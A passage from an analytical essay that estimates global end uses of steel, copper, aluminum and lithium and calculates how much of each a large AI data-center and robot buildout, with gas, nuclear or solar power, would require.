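But Nadella was describing a company that has to order from suppliers, and those suppliers have reasons not to expand. A new transformer factory loses money for its owner if the boom ends before it has paid for itself. An actor that controlled industry could build or convert factories without that worry. Most of the things on the list are made in factories, which usually take less time to build than a mine takes to open. Equipment could then limit the first years of a buildout and metal the later ones. Yergin and colleagues connect the two positions more tightly, since they think a lack of copper could hold back the power grid that AI needs. That can happen only once equipment makers have enough factories and workers to use more copper than they can buy.

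Equipment delays could help mines catch up, since expansions like Bagdad's could go ahead while a buildout waited for transformers. But mining companies invest when they expect buyers. The IEA reports that lithium specialists cut their investment by around 40 percent in 2025, after oversupply pushed prices down. If a transformer shortage kept copper prices low, copper companies might cut back too, leaving too few new mines when the transformers arrived.

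## Where the world's steel, copper, aluminum and lithium go

The redirection argument and the copper forecasts differ first on how much of the world's metal goes into purchases that people could put off. Industry bodies and governments publish end-use shares for each metal, and multiplying a share by the year's tonnage gives a first estimate of how much metal goes to that use. The categories are broad, though, and some combine apartment blocks with railways or refrigerators with factory motors.

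### Steel

Just over half of all steel goes into buildings and infrastructure. The shares below come from the World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures* (2026). The tonnages are those shares multiplied by the 1,718.2 million tonnes of finished steel the world used in 2025.

| Steel, 2025 | Share | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Building and infrastructure | 52% | 893 |
| Mechanical equipment | 16% | 275 |
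| Automotive | 12% | 206 |
| Metal products | 10% | 172 |
| Other transport | 5% | 86 |
| Electrical equipment | 3% | 52 |
| Domestic appliances | 2% | 34 |

The association rounds to whole percentages. One percentage point is 17 million tonnes, so the figure for appliances could be off by a quarter.

Appliances use little of the world's steel. If nobody bought a new appliance for a year, that would free 34 million tonnes, a little over a third of what the United States uses. The car industry uses six times as much steel as appliances do, and construction uses 26 times as much. Redirecting steel on a large scale would therefore depend mostly on construction.

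That row is also the vaguest in the table, because it combines apartment blocks and offices with factories, bridges, railways and roads. It presumably includes the frames and foundations of data centers, so some of the 893 million tonnes already goes to AI infrastructure, but the published split doesn't show how much.

China offers some clues about what the category contains, because it uses nearly half the world's steel and its housing market has been shrinking for years. *Global steel consumption in 2025* (2026), a review by the steel research firm GMK Center, reports that the floor area Chinese developers completed fell by 16.9 percent in the first ten months of 2025. Completed housing fell by 18.9 percent but still made up 249 million of the 349 million square meters completed.

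Measures of floor area leave out bridges and railways, however. GMK Center concludes that demand for long products (the bars, rods and beams that hold up concrete and frames) now comes mainly from infrastructure, industrial buildings, logistics complexes and energy facilities. China's transport ministry invested $167.5 billion in infrastructure between January and May, $120.1 billion of it in roads. If GMK Center is right, less than half of the country's construction bars and beams go into housing. Stopping all apartment construction there would free much less steel than the 52 percent suggests.

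Estimates of China's steel use vary by source. The World Steel Association puts it at 796.0 million tonnes in 2025. The China Iron and Steel Association, cited by GMK Center, estimated 649 million tonnes for the first nine months, an annual rate of about 865 million. The second estimate is probably for crude steel. Converted to finished steel, it would be about 804 million tonnes a year, which would remove most of the difference.

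### Copper

Natural Resources Canada publishes the International Copper Study Group's 2024 end-use shares without stating the tonnage they apply to. They could be shares of refined output, which was 27.5 million tonnes that year, or of total use, which was about 32 million tonnes in 2023, so the table gives both.

| Copper, 2024 | Share | Million tonnes, if shares apply to refined output | Million tonnes, if shares apply to total use |
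|---|---|---|---|
| Building construction | 26% | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Consumer and general products, cooling, electronics | 23% | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Power and telecom networks | 17% | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Transport | 13% | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Industrial equipment | 12% | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Other | 9% | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Construction's listed share of copper use is half its share of steel use, partly because the steel figures combine buildings with infrastructure, while the copper figures list power and telecom networks separately. Construction and these networks together account for 43 percent of copper use.

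Yergin and colleagues counted the copper in the buildings, machines and vehicles that people bought in 2025. Construction accounted for 7.5 million of the 28 million tonnes, or 27 percent, which is very close to the study group's share. They estimate that a typical eight-story building contains about 20 tonnes of copper, mostly in wires and pipes.

The two counts differ widely on consumer goods. Yergin and colleagues put cooling equipment and appliances, a category that includes refrigerators, washing machines, televisions and computers, at 2.3 million tonnes, while the study group's nearest category is at least 6.3 million. The gap is reversed for machinery, where Yergin and colleagues have 6.8 million tonnes and the study group's share works out to between 3.3 and 3.8 million. Machinery and consumer goods together make up about a third of all copper in one count and 35 percent in the other,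 so the two groups most likely draw the line between a consumer product and a machine in different places.

Where that line is drawn affects how much copper redirection appears to free up. Counting the study group's entire 23 percent as household goods gives nearly three times as much copper as Yergin and colleagues' figure. The lower figure is safer, since "general products" could include many things besides household goods.

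A conventional car contains about 25 kilograms of copper and an electric one 2.9 times as much, according to Yergin and colleagues. At those weights, the 22 million electric vehicles sold in 2025 would contain 1.6 million tonnes, but their total for electric vehicles is 2.6 million. Buses and trucks may explain the difference, as they need far more copper than cars, though a million tonnes seems a lot for them to account for. The same calculation for 50 million conventional vehicles gives 1.25 million tonnes, close to the published figure of 1.3 million.

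Statisticians can also sort copper use by function instead of buyer. USGS attributes about three quarters of all use to electrical purposes, including power generation and transmission, building wiring, telecommunications and electronics. An industry association quoted by S&P Global estimates that seven manufacturing regions and six applications account for 70 percent of demand. The applications are motors, cables, transformers, electric vehicles, air conditioning and heat pumps. AI infrastructure also needs motors, cables and transformers, so much of the copper it would take from other users already does a similar job for them.

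### Aluminum

Transport uses more aluminum than construction does because carmakers and aircraft builders will pay more for a lighter metal. Natural Resources Canada publishes the shares in this table, which are estimates by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

| Aluminum, 2024 | Share | Million tonnes, at 71.4 million of primary demand |
|---|---|---|
| Automotive and other transport | 29% | 20.7 |
| Construction | 22% | 15.7 |
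| Foil and packaging | 16% | 11.4 |
| Electrical engineering and electronics | 12% | 8.6 |
| Machinery and equipment | 8% | 5.7 |
| Consumer goods | 4% | 2.9 |
| Other | 9% | 6.4 |

These tonnages are too low because the 71.4 million tonnes covers only primary aluminum, and factories also use a great deal of recycled metal. Recycled metal probably adds most to the packaging and transport rows, since old cans become new cans and many cast car parts are made from remelted alloy. The shares may also describe primary and recycled metal together, in which case multiplying them by primary demand alone gives the right proportions but understates the tonnages.

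Packaging has no row in the other tables. It has the shortest life of any civilian use. A drink can may be melted down within months, while a window frame stays in place for decades. Stopping can production today therefore also means fewer old cans to melt later in the year, so the 11.4 million tonnes is a better guide to what would be available in the first month than over twelve months.

### Lithium

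Almost all lithium now goes into batteries. As recently as 2015, according to IISD, batteries took 35 percent of the world's lithium, and ceramics and glass took nearly as much. Battery makers have since raised their use from 12,000 to 191,000 tonnes a year, while the older uses have grown slowly.

Jaskula estimates that the world used 263,000 tonnes of lithium in 2025. The three indented rows in the table are a rough split of the battery share, explained below.

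| Lithium, 2025 | Share | Tonnes of lithium content |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 88% | 231,000 |
| – vehicles (rough estimate) | 52–70% | 137,000–184,000 |
| – stationary storage (rough estimate) | 13–26% | 35,000–70,000 |
| – electronics and tools (rough estimate) | 5–9% | 12,000–24,000 |
| Ceramics and glass | 4% | 10,500 |
| Lubricating greases | 2% | 5,300 |
| Air treatment, casting powders, medicine and other | 6% | 15,800 |

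The IEA reports that battery demand passed 1.5 terawatt-hours (1.5 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, with stationary storage emerging as a major source of growth. Yergin and colleagues expect yearly additions of storage capacity to grow by 2.7 percent a year and reach 169 gigawatts in 2040, which implies about 113 gigawatts in 2025. Gigawatts measure how fast a battery can deliver energy, not how much it holds. If the average system can run for two to four hours at full power, the systems added in 2025 hold 230 to 450 gigawatt-hours, or 15 to 30 percent of that year's battery demand.

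Phones, laptops and power tools take much less. In 2015, all batteries used 12,000 tonnes of lithium, and some of that was already going into cars. Even if these devices had used all of it and had since doubled their use, they would now take 24,000 tonnes, a tenth of today's battery lithium. Vehicles get the rest, between 60 and 80 percent of battery lithium. That is enough for 40 to 55 kilowatt-hours in each of 22 million electric vehicles, which is plausible for a mix of plug-in hybrids, small Chinese cars and large American ones.

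The total for lithium use may be too low. IEA puts growth in battery demand at more than 35 percent in 2025, but lithium use grew by only 20 percent in Jaskula's figures. If lithium use in batteries had also grown by 35 percent, from IISD's figure of 191,000 tonnes in 2024, it would have reached about 258,000 tonnes. Adding the other uses brings the total to roughly 290,000 tonnes, almost exactly Jaskula's estimate of mine production. That match may be a coincidence. Lithium use could have grown more slowly than battery demand because battery makers used up stored materials or needed less lithium per kilowatt-hour.

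IISD and Jaskula both put world lithium use at 220,000 tonnes, but IISD dates the figure to 2025 and Jaskula to 2024. IISD's date looks like a mistake, since its own chart ends in 2024. The market grows by a fifth or more each year, so misdating a figure by one year creates a large error.

### Metal that already serves the power supply

An AI buildout needs power plants, grid equipment and batteries, all of which other customers are already buying. The tables above include the metal in this equipment, but redirecting it would take it from projects that supply other people's electricity, which are harder to postpone than the purchase of a new car.

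The study group attributes 17 percent of copper use, or about 4.7 million tonnes of refined output, to networks, including telephone lines. Yergin and colleagues count 5.9 million tonnes in grids, solar and wind farms and storage, which is their energy transition category without electric vehicles. Plants that burn fossil fuels add half a million tonnes, bringing the sum to 6.4 million, or 23 percent of all the copper they count. The higher figure is probably nearer the truth, since the study group may well count generators as industrial equipment.

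The total of 28 million tonnes also includes data centers. The core and energy-transition categories in Yergin and colleagues add up to about 27 million. This leaves around a million tonnes for data centers and defense together, though rounding could change that by several hundred thousand.

Electrical uses account for 12 percent of aluminum, or 8.6 million tonnes, but that figure includes electronics. Yergin and colleagues explain that utilities often choose aluminum for overhead lines because it is cheaper and lighter, and prefer copper underground, where a thinner cable is an advantage. About 80 percent of Europe's local distribution lines are underground, compared with roughly 30 percent in North America and Asia. The same grid expansion would therefore use more copper and less aluminum in Germany than in Texas.

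The share used for power supply is hardest to estimate for steel. The electrical equipment row, which includes transformers and motors, is 52 million tonnes, or 3 percent of the total. But the steel in a power station's frame counts as construction, a turbine probably counts as mechanical equipment, and a wind tower could go in either of those rows. China alone planned to add 94 gigawatts of wind power in 2025, up from a record 80 gigawatts the year before, according to GMK Center. Power supply therefore likely uses more than 3 percent of steel, even though some of the steel in the electrical equipment row goes to other uses. The World Steel Association lists 2025 exports of 5.1 million tonnes of the special sheet used in the cores of transformers and motors, about 1 percent of all steel exports.

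By the rough split above, stationary storage uses 13 to 26 percent of lithium. The batteries go mostly to grid operators and solar farm owners, so a data center that wanted them would compete directly with those buyers.

The energy sector's demand for key energy minerals is growing faster than demand from other uses. The IEA estimates that the sector, which includes electric vehicles, accounted for about 75 percent of the growth in demand for these minerals in 2025, up from 70 percent a year earlier. If that continues, the share of copper and lithium going to slower-growing consumer uses will shrink each year that an AI buildout is delayed.

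### What factories cut off

Not all the metal a factory buys ends up in its products. When a press stamps a car door from a flat sheet, for example, it cuts out the space for the window, and the offcut goes back to a furnace. Some of the tonnages above include these offcuts and others don't.

In 2025, offcuts made up about 26 percent of what Merrill counts as the apparent supply of aluminum in the United States. Copper manufacturing seems to lose less. Yergin and colleagues count 28 million tonnes of copper in finished products, while total use, measured as what mills process, is 32 million tonnes. The difference of 4 million tonnes, or one eighth of total use, is a crude estimate of the losses. It is probably a little low, because the total use figure is two years older and use has grown since.

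The car industry is the clearest example of steel being cut away as scrap during manufacturing. By Todd's figures, the world's new cars weigh 135 million tonnes a year, including their glass, plastic and batteries. The automotive industry uses 206 million tonnes of steel, so at least about 70 million tonnes of it doesn't end up in new cars. Some goes into trucks, buses, trailers and spare parts, but a good part must be offcuts. Construction probably wastes much less, since builders can order reinforcing bars and beams close to the length needed.

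Offcuts complicate redirection because steelworks reuse them as scrap. Suppose a car plant buys 100 tonnes of steel sheet a month, puts 60 tonnes into cars and returns 40 tonnes to the steelworks as scrap. The steelworks needs only 60 tonnes of new metal a month to keep the plant supplied. Now suppose an actor closes the plant and orders 100 tonnes of beams a month instead, of which only 5% comes back as offcuts. The steelworks can fill the first month's order using the car plant's last scrap. After that it receives at least 35 tonnes less scrap each month, and with 60 tonnes of new metal it can supply only about 63 tonnes of beams.

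Steelmakers could make up the difference with iron ore, since many blast furnaces have spare capacity. Aluminum producers would find that harder, because China's smelters already run at full capacity. Finished steel use includes recycled metal, so the steel table overstates how much steel redirection could permanently free. The aluminum table does not have this problem, because primary aluminum demand counts only new metal.

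### How much of it is in China

China uses far more of each of the four metals than any other country, though its share depends on whether one counts the metal when a factory buys it or when a customer buys the finished product. The table uses both measures because neither covers every use.

| What | World | China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished steel, all uses, 2025 | 1,718 million tonnes | 796 million | 46% |
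| Steel in car plants, 2025 (estimate) | 206 million tonnes | about 74 million | about 36% |
| Refined copper, all uses, 2024 | nearly 27 million tonnes | about 16 million | nearly 60% |
| Copper in new buildings, 2025 | 7.5 million tonnes | about 3 million | nearly 40% |
| Primary aluminum, all uses, 2024 | 71.4 million tonnes | 42 million | 59% |
| Lithium compounds produced, 2025 | about 1.3 million tonnes LCE | 0.82 million | 63% |

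China's steel use has fallen steeply, from 954 million tonnes in 2021 to 796 million. India is second with 160 million tonnes, and the European Union and North America use about 135 million each, according to the World Steel Association. The car-plant estimate assumes that a Chinese car takes as much steel as any other. It divides the Chinese government's 2025 target of 32.3 million cars, cited in GMK Center's review, by Todd's world total of 90 million.

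Electric car production is more concentrated in China. The same Chinese plan included 15.5 million electric and hybrid cars, about 70 percent of the worldwide sales counted by Yergin and colleagues. Most of the lithium that goes into vehicles therefore passes through Chinese car plants. According to IISD, battery makers' lithium use grew almost 30-fold in China and about 16-fold worldwide between 2015 and 2024, so China's share of battery lithium nearly doubled. Chinese shipyards accounted for 51.7 percent of the world's ship completions in the first half of 2025.

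The two copper rows differ partly because they describe different stages. A sponsored article from Reuters (2025), which cites the International Energy Agency, reports that China consumed nearly 60 percent of the world's refined copper in 2024 and the United States only 6 percent. China's figure counts copper arriving at its mills. Yergin and colleagues count copper where people use the finished product, so a washing machine shipped from China to Europe counts as European. On their count, China's share of the copper in construction has risen from 34 percent in 2000 to nearly 40 percent, and India's from 4 to 11 percent. Buildings are used where they are built, so one would expect China's share to be lower in construction than in goods that it exports.

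Exports of finished goods are now large enough to distort the usual statistics on metal use. *In charts*, an analysis by the metal-market research firm Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, attributes part of the growth in China's copper demand to rising exports of semi-finished copper and of products such as cars and washing machines. American use of copper in finished products rose by more than a million tonnes in 15 years, and imports met all of the increase.

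The World Steel Association measures the same thing for steel. In 2024, Chinese factories and builders used 857 million tonnes. China's exports of machines, vehicles and other products contained 127 million tonnes more steel than its imports of such goods, equal to about 15 percent of that use. Worldwide, internationally traded goods contained 410 million tonnes of steel, equal to almost a quarter of all steel use, although some of this trade is between European Union countries.

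The Chinese government, unlike others, could therefore redirect the steel, copper and aluminum in exported goods and leave its own households' purchases alone, so buyers abroad would be the first to go without new appliances. By contrast, American factories and builders used 89 million tonnes of steel in 2024, and the country's imported goods contained 36 million tonnes more steel than its exported goods. An order to American mills would not redirect those 36 million tonnes, because the steel arrives already made into products such as cars and dishwashers.

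## How much metal AI infrastructure needs

Estimates of how much copper a data center needs differ by more than a factor of ten, though statisticians agree fairly closely on how much the world uses each year. Analysts express the need as metal intensity, the tonnes of a metal per unit built, usually per megawatt of capacity for data centers. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projects that a single campus in Wisconsin will draw 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027.

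### Where the 27-tonne figure comes from

News articles and mining companies often say a data center contains 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. *Why AI tools and data centres are driving copper demand* (2025), by BHP, one of the largest copper miners, attributes the number to a study of Microsoft's $500 million Chicago data center, which opened in 2009 and used 2,177 tonnes of copper. BHP's footnote leads only to an infographic that Visual Capitalist made for a copper trade body. Fastmarkets, which reports commodity prices, attributes the number to unnamed "industry pundits".

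The tonnage figure predates all of these. *Inside Microsoft Chicago data center*, a blog post by warnajith (2010), listed 2,400 tons of copper, 3,400 tons of steel and 26,000 cubic yards of concrete. If those are American short tons, the copper comes to 2,177 tonnes, so the precise-looking metric figure is probably a conversion of a round number from when the data center opened.

The megawatts are harder to explain, because 2,177 tonnes at 27 tonnes per megawatt would serve about 80 megawatts, more than either reported capacity for the site. Josefsberg, who ran Microsoft's data center infrastructure at the time, wrote in *Microsoft Brings Two More Mega Data Centers Online in July* that the site had 60 megawatts of critical power (the power that reaches the servers), with only 30 of those in the first phase. Data Center Knowledge toured the building at its opening and reported a capacity of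 30 megawatts, with the second phase still an empty shell.

The building used 36 tonnes of copper per megawatt if the copper served all 60 megawatts, or 73 if it served only the first phase. Including the electricity for cooling, which added 22 percent at this site, lowers the 36 to about 30, the closest the published numbers come to 27. The building is a poor model for AI in any case, since Yergin and colleagues put a traditional server rack at 5 to 15 kilowatts and an AI rack at 100 to 1,000.

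### Copper estimates from 2024 to 2026

The 27-tonne figure is still within the range of recent estimates. According to S&P Global (2024), the bank Macquarie estimated that a modern data center uses only 4.2 tonnes of copper per megawatt, while J.P. Morgan and Bloomberg Intelligence used figures between 20 and 40. Macquarie attributed its low estimate partly to fiber optics replacing copper data cables. Yergin and colleagues expect the same change but think it saves only 4 to 5 tonnes per megawatt out of 30 to 40, so fiber can't explain most of the gap between the estimates.

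Yergin and colleagues added up the copper in each kind of equipment, including spares. Data centers commonly install one more of each critical machine than they need, or duplicate the whole set, so a count without spares will be lower. The study's figure rises to 47 tonnes for AI training centers in China and falls to 21 for cryptocurrency mining.

Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* gives other estimates of copper use. Some analysts assume 10 to 15 tonnes for traditional data centers and 25 to 30 for AI data centers. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, suggested 66 tonnes, but that covers a data center's whole life, including refits, and a buildout initially needs only the copper for the first installation.

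Wood Mackenzie told the same outlet that about 700,000 tonnes of copper will go into data centers themselves between now and 2030. Its later release, *Data centre metals demand isn’t an asset story. It’s a grid story* (2026), puts current capacity additions at 15 to 20 gigawatts a year. Five years at that rate would add 75 to 100 gigawatts, so 700,000 tonnes works out to 7 to 9 tonnes per megawatt. *Data centres, copper and the power paradox*, written for Wood Mackenzie by Kettle, Griffiths and Sriram, gives about 20 tonnes per megawatt. The two figures are consistent if the 20 tonnes includes power lines and generators, because the firm thinks the whole system uses three to four times as much metal as the building.

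The calculations below use 35 tonnes of copper, the middle of Yergin and colleagues' range. Their count is the most detailed, but it is on the high side. Any error therefore probably overstates the copper a buildout would need, which makes this a stricter test of the redirection argument.

### Nvidia's half-million-ton error

One published number was far outside this range. In 2025 Nvidia argued for a new way to distribute electricity in data centers. Servers now receive it at 54 volts through thick copper strips called busbars. Nvidia calculated that a one-megawatt rack would need up to 200 kilograms of them. It also said that the busbars in a one-gigawatt data center could require "up to half a million tons of copper". AIwire (2025) reprinted that sentence, and a copy on Nvidia's forum still includes it.

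A gigawatt would power a thousand such racks, which would need 200 tonnes of copper at 200 kilograms of copper each. The published figure of 500,000 tons was 2,500 times too high. According to investingLive's *The 500,000-ton typo*, the research firm Thunder Said Energy pointed out the error in January 2026 and guessed that Nvidia had meant half a million pounds, or 227 tonnes. By then the Copper Development Association and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to boost AI server racks to megawatt scale* had already repeated the wrong figure. If that figure had been right, the data centers now built worldwide each year would need between a quarter and a third of all refined copper for their busbars alone. Nvidia's post now gives 200,000 kilograms, although its update note mentions only other changes.

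Correcting the error barely changes the total, since busbars of this kind account for 0.2 of the 35 tonnes. Nvidia's actual proposal, to deliver power at 800 volts from 2027, could matter more. A higher voltage carries the same power with less current, so the conductors can be thinner, and Nvidia expects those along the rows of racks to need 45 percent less copper. Transformers, chillers and the power lines outside would need as much copper as before. *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*, a 2026 Reuters column by Home, lists this change and fiber optics among the reasons copper demand may disappoint the people betting on it.

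### Steel and aluminum inside the data center

Aluminum goes mostly into cooling equipment (about 55 percent) and racks and enclosures (about 25 percent), according to Wood Mackenzie. The firm expects this use to peak at 0.6 to 0.9 million tonnes a year and construction to peak at 30 to 33 gigawatts a year. These forecasts imply 18 to 30 tonnes of aluminum per megawatt, and 25 is a reasonable working figure. Adding 35 tonnes of copper gives 60 tonnes per megawatt, the low end of the 60 to 70 tonnes of minerals that Home quotes from the World Economic Forum.

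The evidence on steel is much thinner. The Chicago building's 3,400 tons work out to about 51 tonnes per megawatt if they served the full 60 megawatts, or 103 if they served only the first phase. A working figure of 75 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Newer buildings hold far more computing power, which lowers the steel per megawatt, but the builder's tally of structural steel probably left out generators, chillers and racks.

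### Adding the power supply

A data center that runs around the clock needs a steady gigawatt of power for every gigawatt of capacity. Gas, nuclear, and solar panels with batteries can each supply it, but they require very different amounts of metal.

Yergin and colleagues put fossil power plants at about 3.3 tonnes of copper per megawatt. A 1.25-gigawatt gas plant, which allows for some spare capacity, would contain about 4,000 tonnes. A nuclear plant has the same kind of generator and transformers, plus more pumps and safety cabling. At an assumed 4 tonnes per megawatt, a 1.1-gigawatt nuclear plant would also need about 4,000 tonnes. The two plants differ mostly in steel, because a reactor needs a pressure vessel, heavy piping and a lot of reinforced concrete.

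Solar panels need only 2.2 tonnes of copper per megawatt, but they produce nothing at night. In a sunny place they average about a quarter of their rated power, so a steady gigawatt takes four gigawatts of panels, or more realistically five, to cover battery losses and short winter days. Five gigawatts of panels contain 11,000 tonnes of copper. Batteries must supply the data center for perhaps 16 hours a day, which takes 16 gigawatt-hours of storage.

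Those batteries contain more copper than the panels do. Yergin and colleagues estimate that grid batteries used 0.3 million tonnes of copper in 2025. The world probably added 230 to 450 gigawatt-hours of them that year, which implies about one tonne per megawatt-hour, or 16,000 tonnes for the 16 gigawatt-hours. The lithium estimate assumes about 150 tonnes per gigawatt-hour, since 1.5 terawatt-hours of batteries used 231,000 tonnes in 2025. The panels and batteries still couldn't power a data center through a cloudy week, so a real one would also need a gas plant or a grid connection.

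The amount of metal needed varies most for grid connections. Yergin and colleagues give 19.5 tonnes of copper per kilometer of underground transmission cable. If that describes a single cable, a 20-kilometer connection with two circuits of three cables each would need about 2,300 tonnes. An overhead line would use aluminum on steel towers and almost no copper. A connection can also require the utility to reinforce lines far from the site, and forecasters disagree widely about how much of that to attribute to the data center. In the Tom's Hardware article, Wood Mackenzie's Peter Schmitz says that up to 5 million tonnes of copper could go into new lines for data centers by 2030, while the consultancy CRU counts only 1.1 million as directly associated with them.

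### One gigawatt in full

The table adds these up for one gigawatt. The copper figures for gas plants, solar plants and batteries are based on Yergin and colleagues. The steel and aluminum figures for power plants, batteries and grid connections are round working assumptions, such as 20 tonnes of steel per megawatt of gas plant, 55 for nuclear and 50 for solar, and 10 tonnes of aluminum per megawatt of solar panels, mostly in frames and cables. The true value of each could be half or double the assumed one. The data center row includes one hour of batteries to cover outages and smooth the sudden power swings AI chips cause.

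| Tonnes per gigawatt | Copper | Aluminum | Steel | Lithium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 35,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 150 |
| Grid connection | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Gas plant, 1.25 GW | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| or nuclear plant, 1.1 GW | 4,000 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| or solar, 5 GW, with 16 GWh of batteries | 27,000 | 66,000 | 280,000 | 2,400 |
| **Total with gas** | 44,000 | 36,000 | 115,000 | 150 |
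| **Total with nuclear** | 44,000 | 36,000 | 150,000 | 150 |
| **Total with solar and batteries** | 67,000 | 101,000 | 370,000 | 2,550 |

Solar with batteries raises copper use by half, nearly triples aluminum, more than triples steel, and multiplies lithium by 17.

As a rough check, Wood Mackenzie's estimates imply 25 to 39 tonnes of copper and aluminum per megawatt for the building alone. Three to four times that is 75 to 155 tonnes for the whole system, compared with the table's totals of 80 with gas and 168 with solar. The firm assumes a smaller building and a larger power system, but its totals are nearly the same.

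These tonnages count only the metal in finished equipment. Factories would have to buy about a seventh more copper to allow for offcuts, if making this equipment wastes the same share of copper as making the average product.

### From 10 to 1,000 gigawatts a year

The next table shows the totals, multiplied by three rates of construction, as shares of world output in 2025, which was 29 million tonnes of refined copper, 74 million of primary aluminum, 1,718 million of finished steel and 0.29 million of lithium. Nuclear would give the same results as gas, except that the share for steel would be about a third higher.

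| Built per year | Power source | Copper | Aluminum | Steel | Lithium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | Gas | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| 10 GW | Solar and batteries | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 100 GW | Gas | 15% | 5% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 100 GW | Solar and batteries | 23% | 14% | 2% | 88% |
| 1,000 GW | Gas | 152% | 49% | 7% | 52% |
| 1,000 GW | Solar and batteries | 231% | 136% | 22% | 880% |

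With gas or nuclear power, copper is the tightest constraint. The buildout would need a fifth of the world's refined copper at about 130 gigawatts a year, but wouldn't need a fifth of the lithium or aluminum until roughly 400 gigawatts a year. With solar and batteries, lithium is the tightest constraint, reaching a fifth of world output at only 23 gigawatts a year, compared with 87 for copper. Steel is never the tightest of the four. Even with solar power, 100 gigawatts a year would need only 2 percent of the world's steel, so the poor evidence on steel per megawatt hardly matters until construction is far larger.

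Lithium use depends heavily on how many hours of batteries a data center needs. If gas plants covered most of the night and batteries only four hours, lithium use at 100 gigawatts a year would fall from 88 percent of world output to about 26 percent. Batteries that use sodium instead of lithium would lower it further. The 88 percent figure assumes that data centers run on solar alone, which isn't necessary, so it is closer to a warning about one design than a forecast.

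The copper result is less sensitive to the power source, because the data center itself accounts for at least half the copper in every case. It depends more on the disputed figure for copper needed per megawatt. If the whole system needed only the 20 tonnes per megawatt that Kettle and colleagues give, 100 gigawatts a year would take 7 percent of the world's copper instead of 15 to 23 percent. If the buildout doubled every year, this would delay the copper limit by one to two years.

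The same rates of construction would strain the factories that make power equipment. At 100 gigawatts a year, the gas version needs 125 gigawatts of new gas plants, but Yergin and colleagues count only 77 gigawatts added worldwide in 2025. The solar version needs 500 gigawatts of panels, not far below the 600 gigawatts they expect the world to install in an average year. It also needs more batteries than went into electric cars, grids and phones combined last year.

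A buildout could avoid some of this by taking electricity from existing users, but that would also reduce its metal supply. Kettle and colleagues point out that data centers and metal producers compete for the same power. An aluminum smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so the electricity a one-gigawatt data center uses in a year could make about 625,000 tonnes of aluminum, 17 times as much as the data center and its gas plant contain. An actor that closed smelters to run data centers would lose far more aluminum than it saved by not building a power plant.

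### Where the world stands now

The world is already adding data center capacity faster than the rate in the smallest row of the table. Wood Mackenzie estimates that 15 to 20 gigawatts are added each year, and figures from Yergin and colleagues agree. They put capacity at 100 gigawatts in 2022 and expect 550 gigawatts in 2040, which they describe as 3.6 times the current level. That implies a current level of about 153 gigawatts, an increase of about 18 gigawatts a year since 2022. Both counts include data centers for ordinary cloud services, so the part that serves AI is smaller.

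If 18 gigawatts are added each year, the totals for one gigawatt imply annual copper use of 0.8 million tonnes with gas power and 1.2 million with solar. Yergin and colleagues estimate 1.1 million tonnes for 2025, or 3.8 percent of refined output. In early 2025, BHP estimated about half a million tonnes, which may cover only the data centers themselves. According to The Oregon Group, the IEA expected only 512,000 tonnes in 2030. Data centers and their power supply therefore take somewhere between 2 and 4 percent of the world's copper. Their share of the insulated wire and cable market is slightly higher, at 4 to 5 percent, and could reach 9 to 11 percent by 2030, CRU's Egest Balla told Tom's Hardware.

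By the same arithmetic, data centers take about 1 to 2.5 percent of the aluminum and well under 1 percent of the steel. The OECD credits data center construction with supporting American steelmakers, but total steel demand in the United States grew by only 0.7 percent in 2025. Lithium's share is hard to estimate. It would be 16 percent if every new data center ran on solar and batteries, but most draw power from the grid, so the true share is probably nearer the 1 percent estimated for data centers that run on gas.

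Going from 18 to 100 gigawatts a year would take about two and a half doublings, and reaching 1,000 would take nearly six. Ordinary forecasts are far below both levels. Yergin and colleagues expect up to 30 gigawatts a year through 2030, and Wood Mackenzie expects a peak of 30 to 33 in the early 2030s. Home doubts that construction will keep up even with current announcements. A data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, but between 2018 and 2023 American projects waited an average of four years for a grid connection. Home also quotes a study by Oxford's Smith School and the broker Marex that calls many announced megawatts "bragawatts".

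### Robots

Each robot needs much less metal, so total demand depends on how many are built. Yergin and colleagues estimate that a humanoid robot weighs about 60 kilograms and contains 4 to 8 kilograms of copper in its battery, wiring and motor windings. Castilloux's claim that 10 billion robots would take four years of copper production implies 9 to 12 kilograms of copper per robot, depending on whether he meant mined or refined copper.

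He also told S&P Global that those robots would need more than ten times the world's current lithium production. That is about 0.3 kilograms per robot, enough for a battery of roughly 2 kilowatt-hours, which would run it for eight hours at 240 watts.

A robot's total weight limits how much steel and aluminum it can contain. A billion robots a year would use 3.5 percent of the world's finished steel if they were made entirely of steel, or 81 percent of primary aluminum output if they were made entirely of aluminum. The table assumes 20 kilograms of each metal per robot, which leaves 20 kilograms for copper, the rest of the battery, plastics and electronics.

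| Robots per year | Copper (6 kg each) | Aluminum (20 kg) | Steel (20 kg) | Lithium (0.29 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 2% | 3% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 21% | 27% | 1% | 100% |

Building a million robots a year, Elon Musk's eventual target for Tesla, would have no noticeable effect on the steel, copper, aluminum or lithium markets. Building a hundred million a year would use less copper than data centers do today. Lithium would run short first, as it would for solar-powered data centers. Smaller batteries, swapped or recharged more often, would need proportionally less lithium.

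The factories that make the robots need metal too. Plants for a billion 60-kilogram robots a year would weigh under 40 million tonnes, at the ratio of factory weight to yearly output in *AI 2027*'s Shanghai example. Even if they were all steel, that would be about 2 percent of one year's world steel output, and the plants would last for many years.

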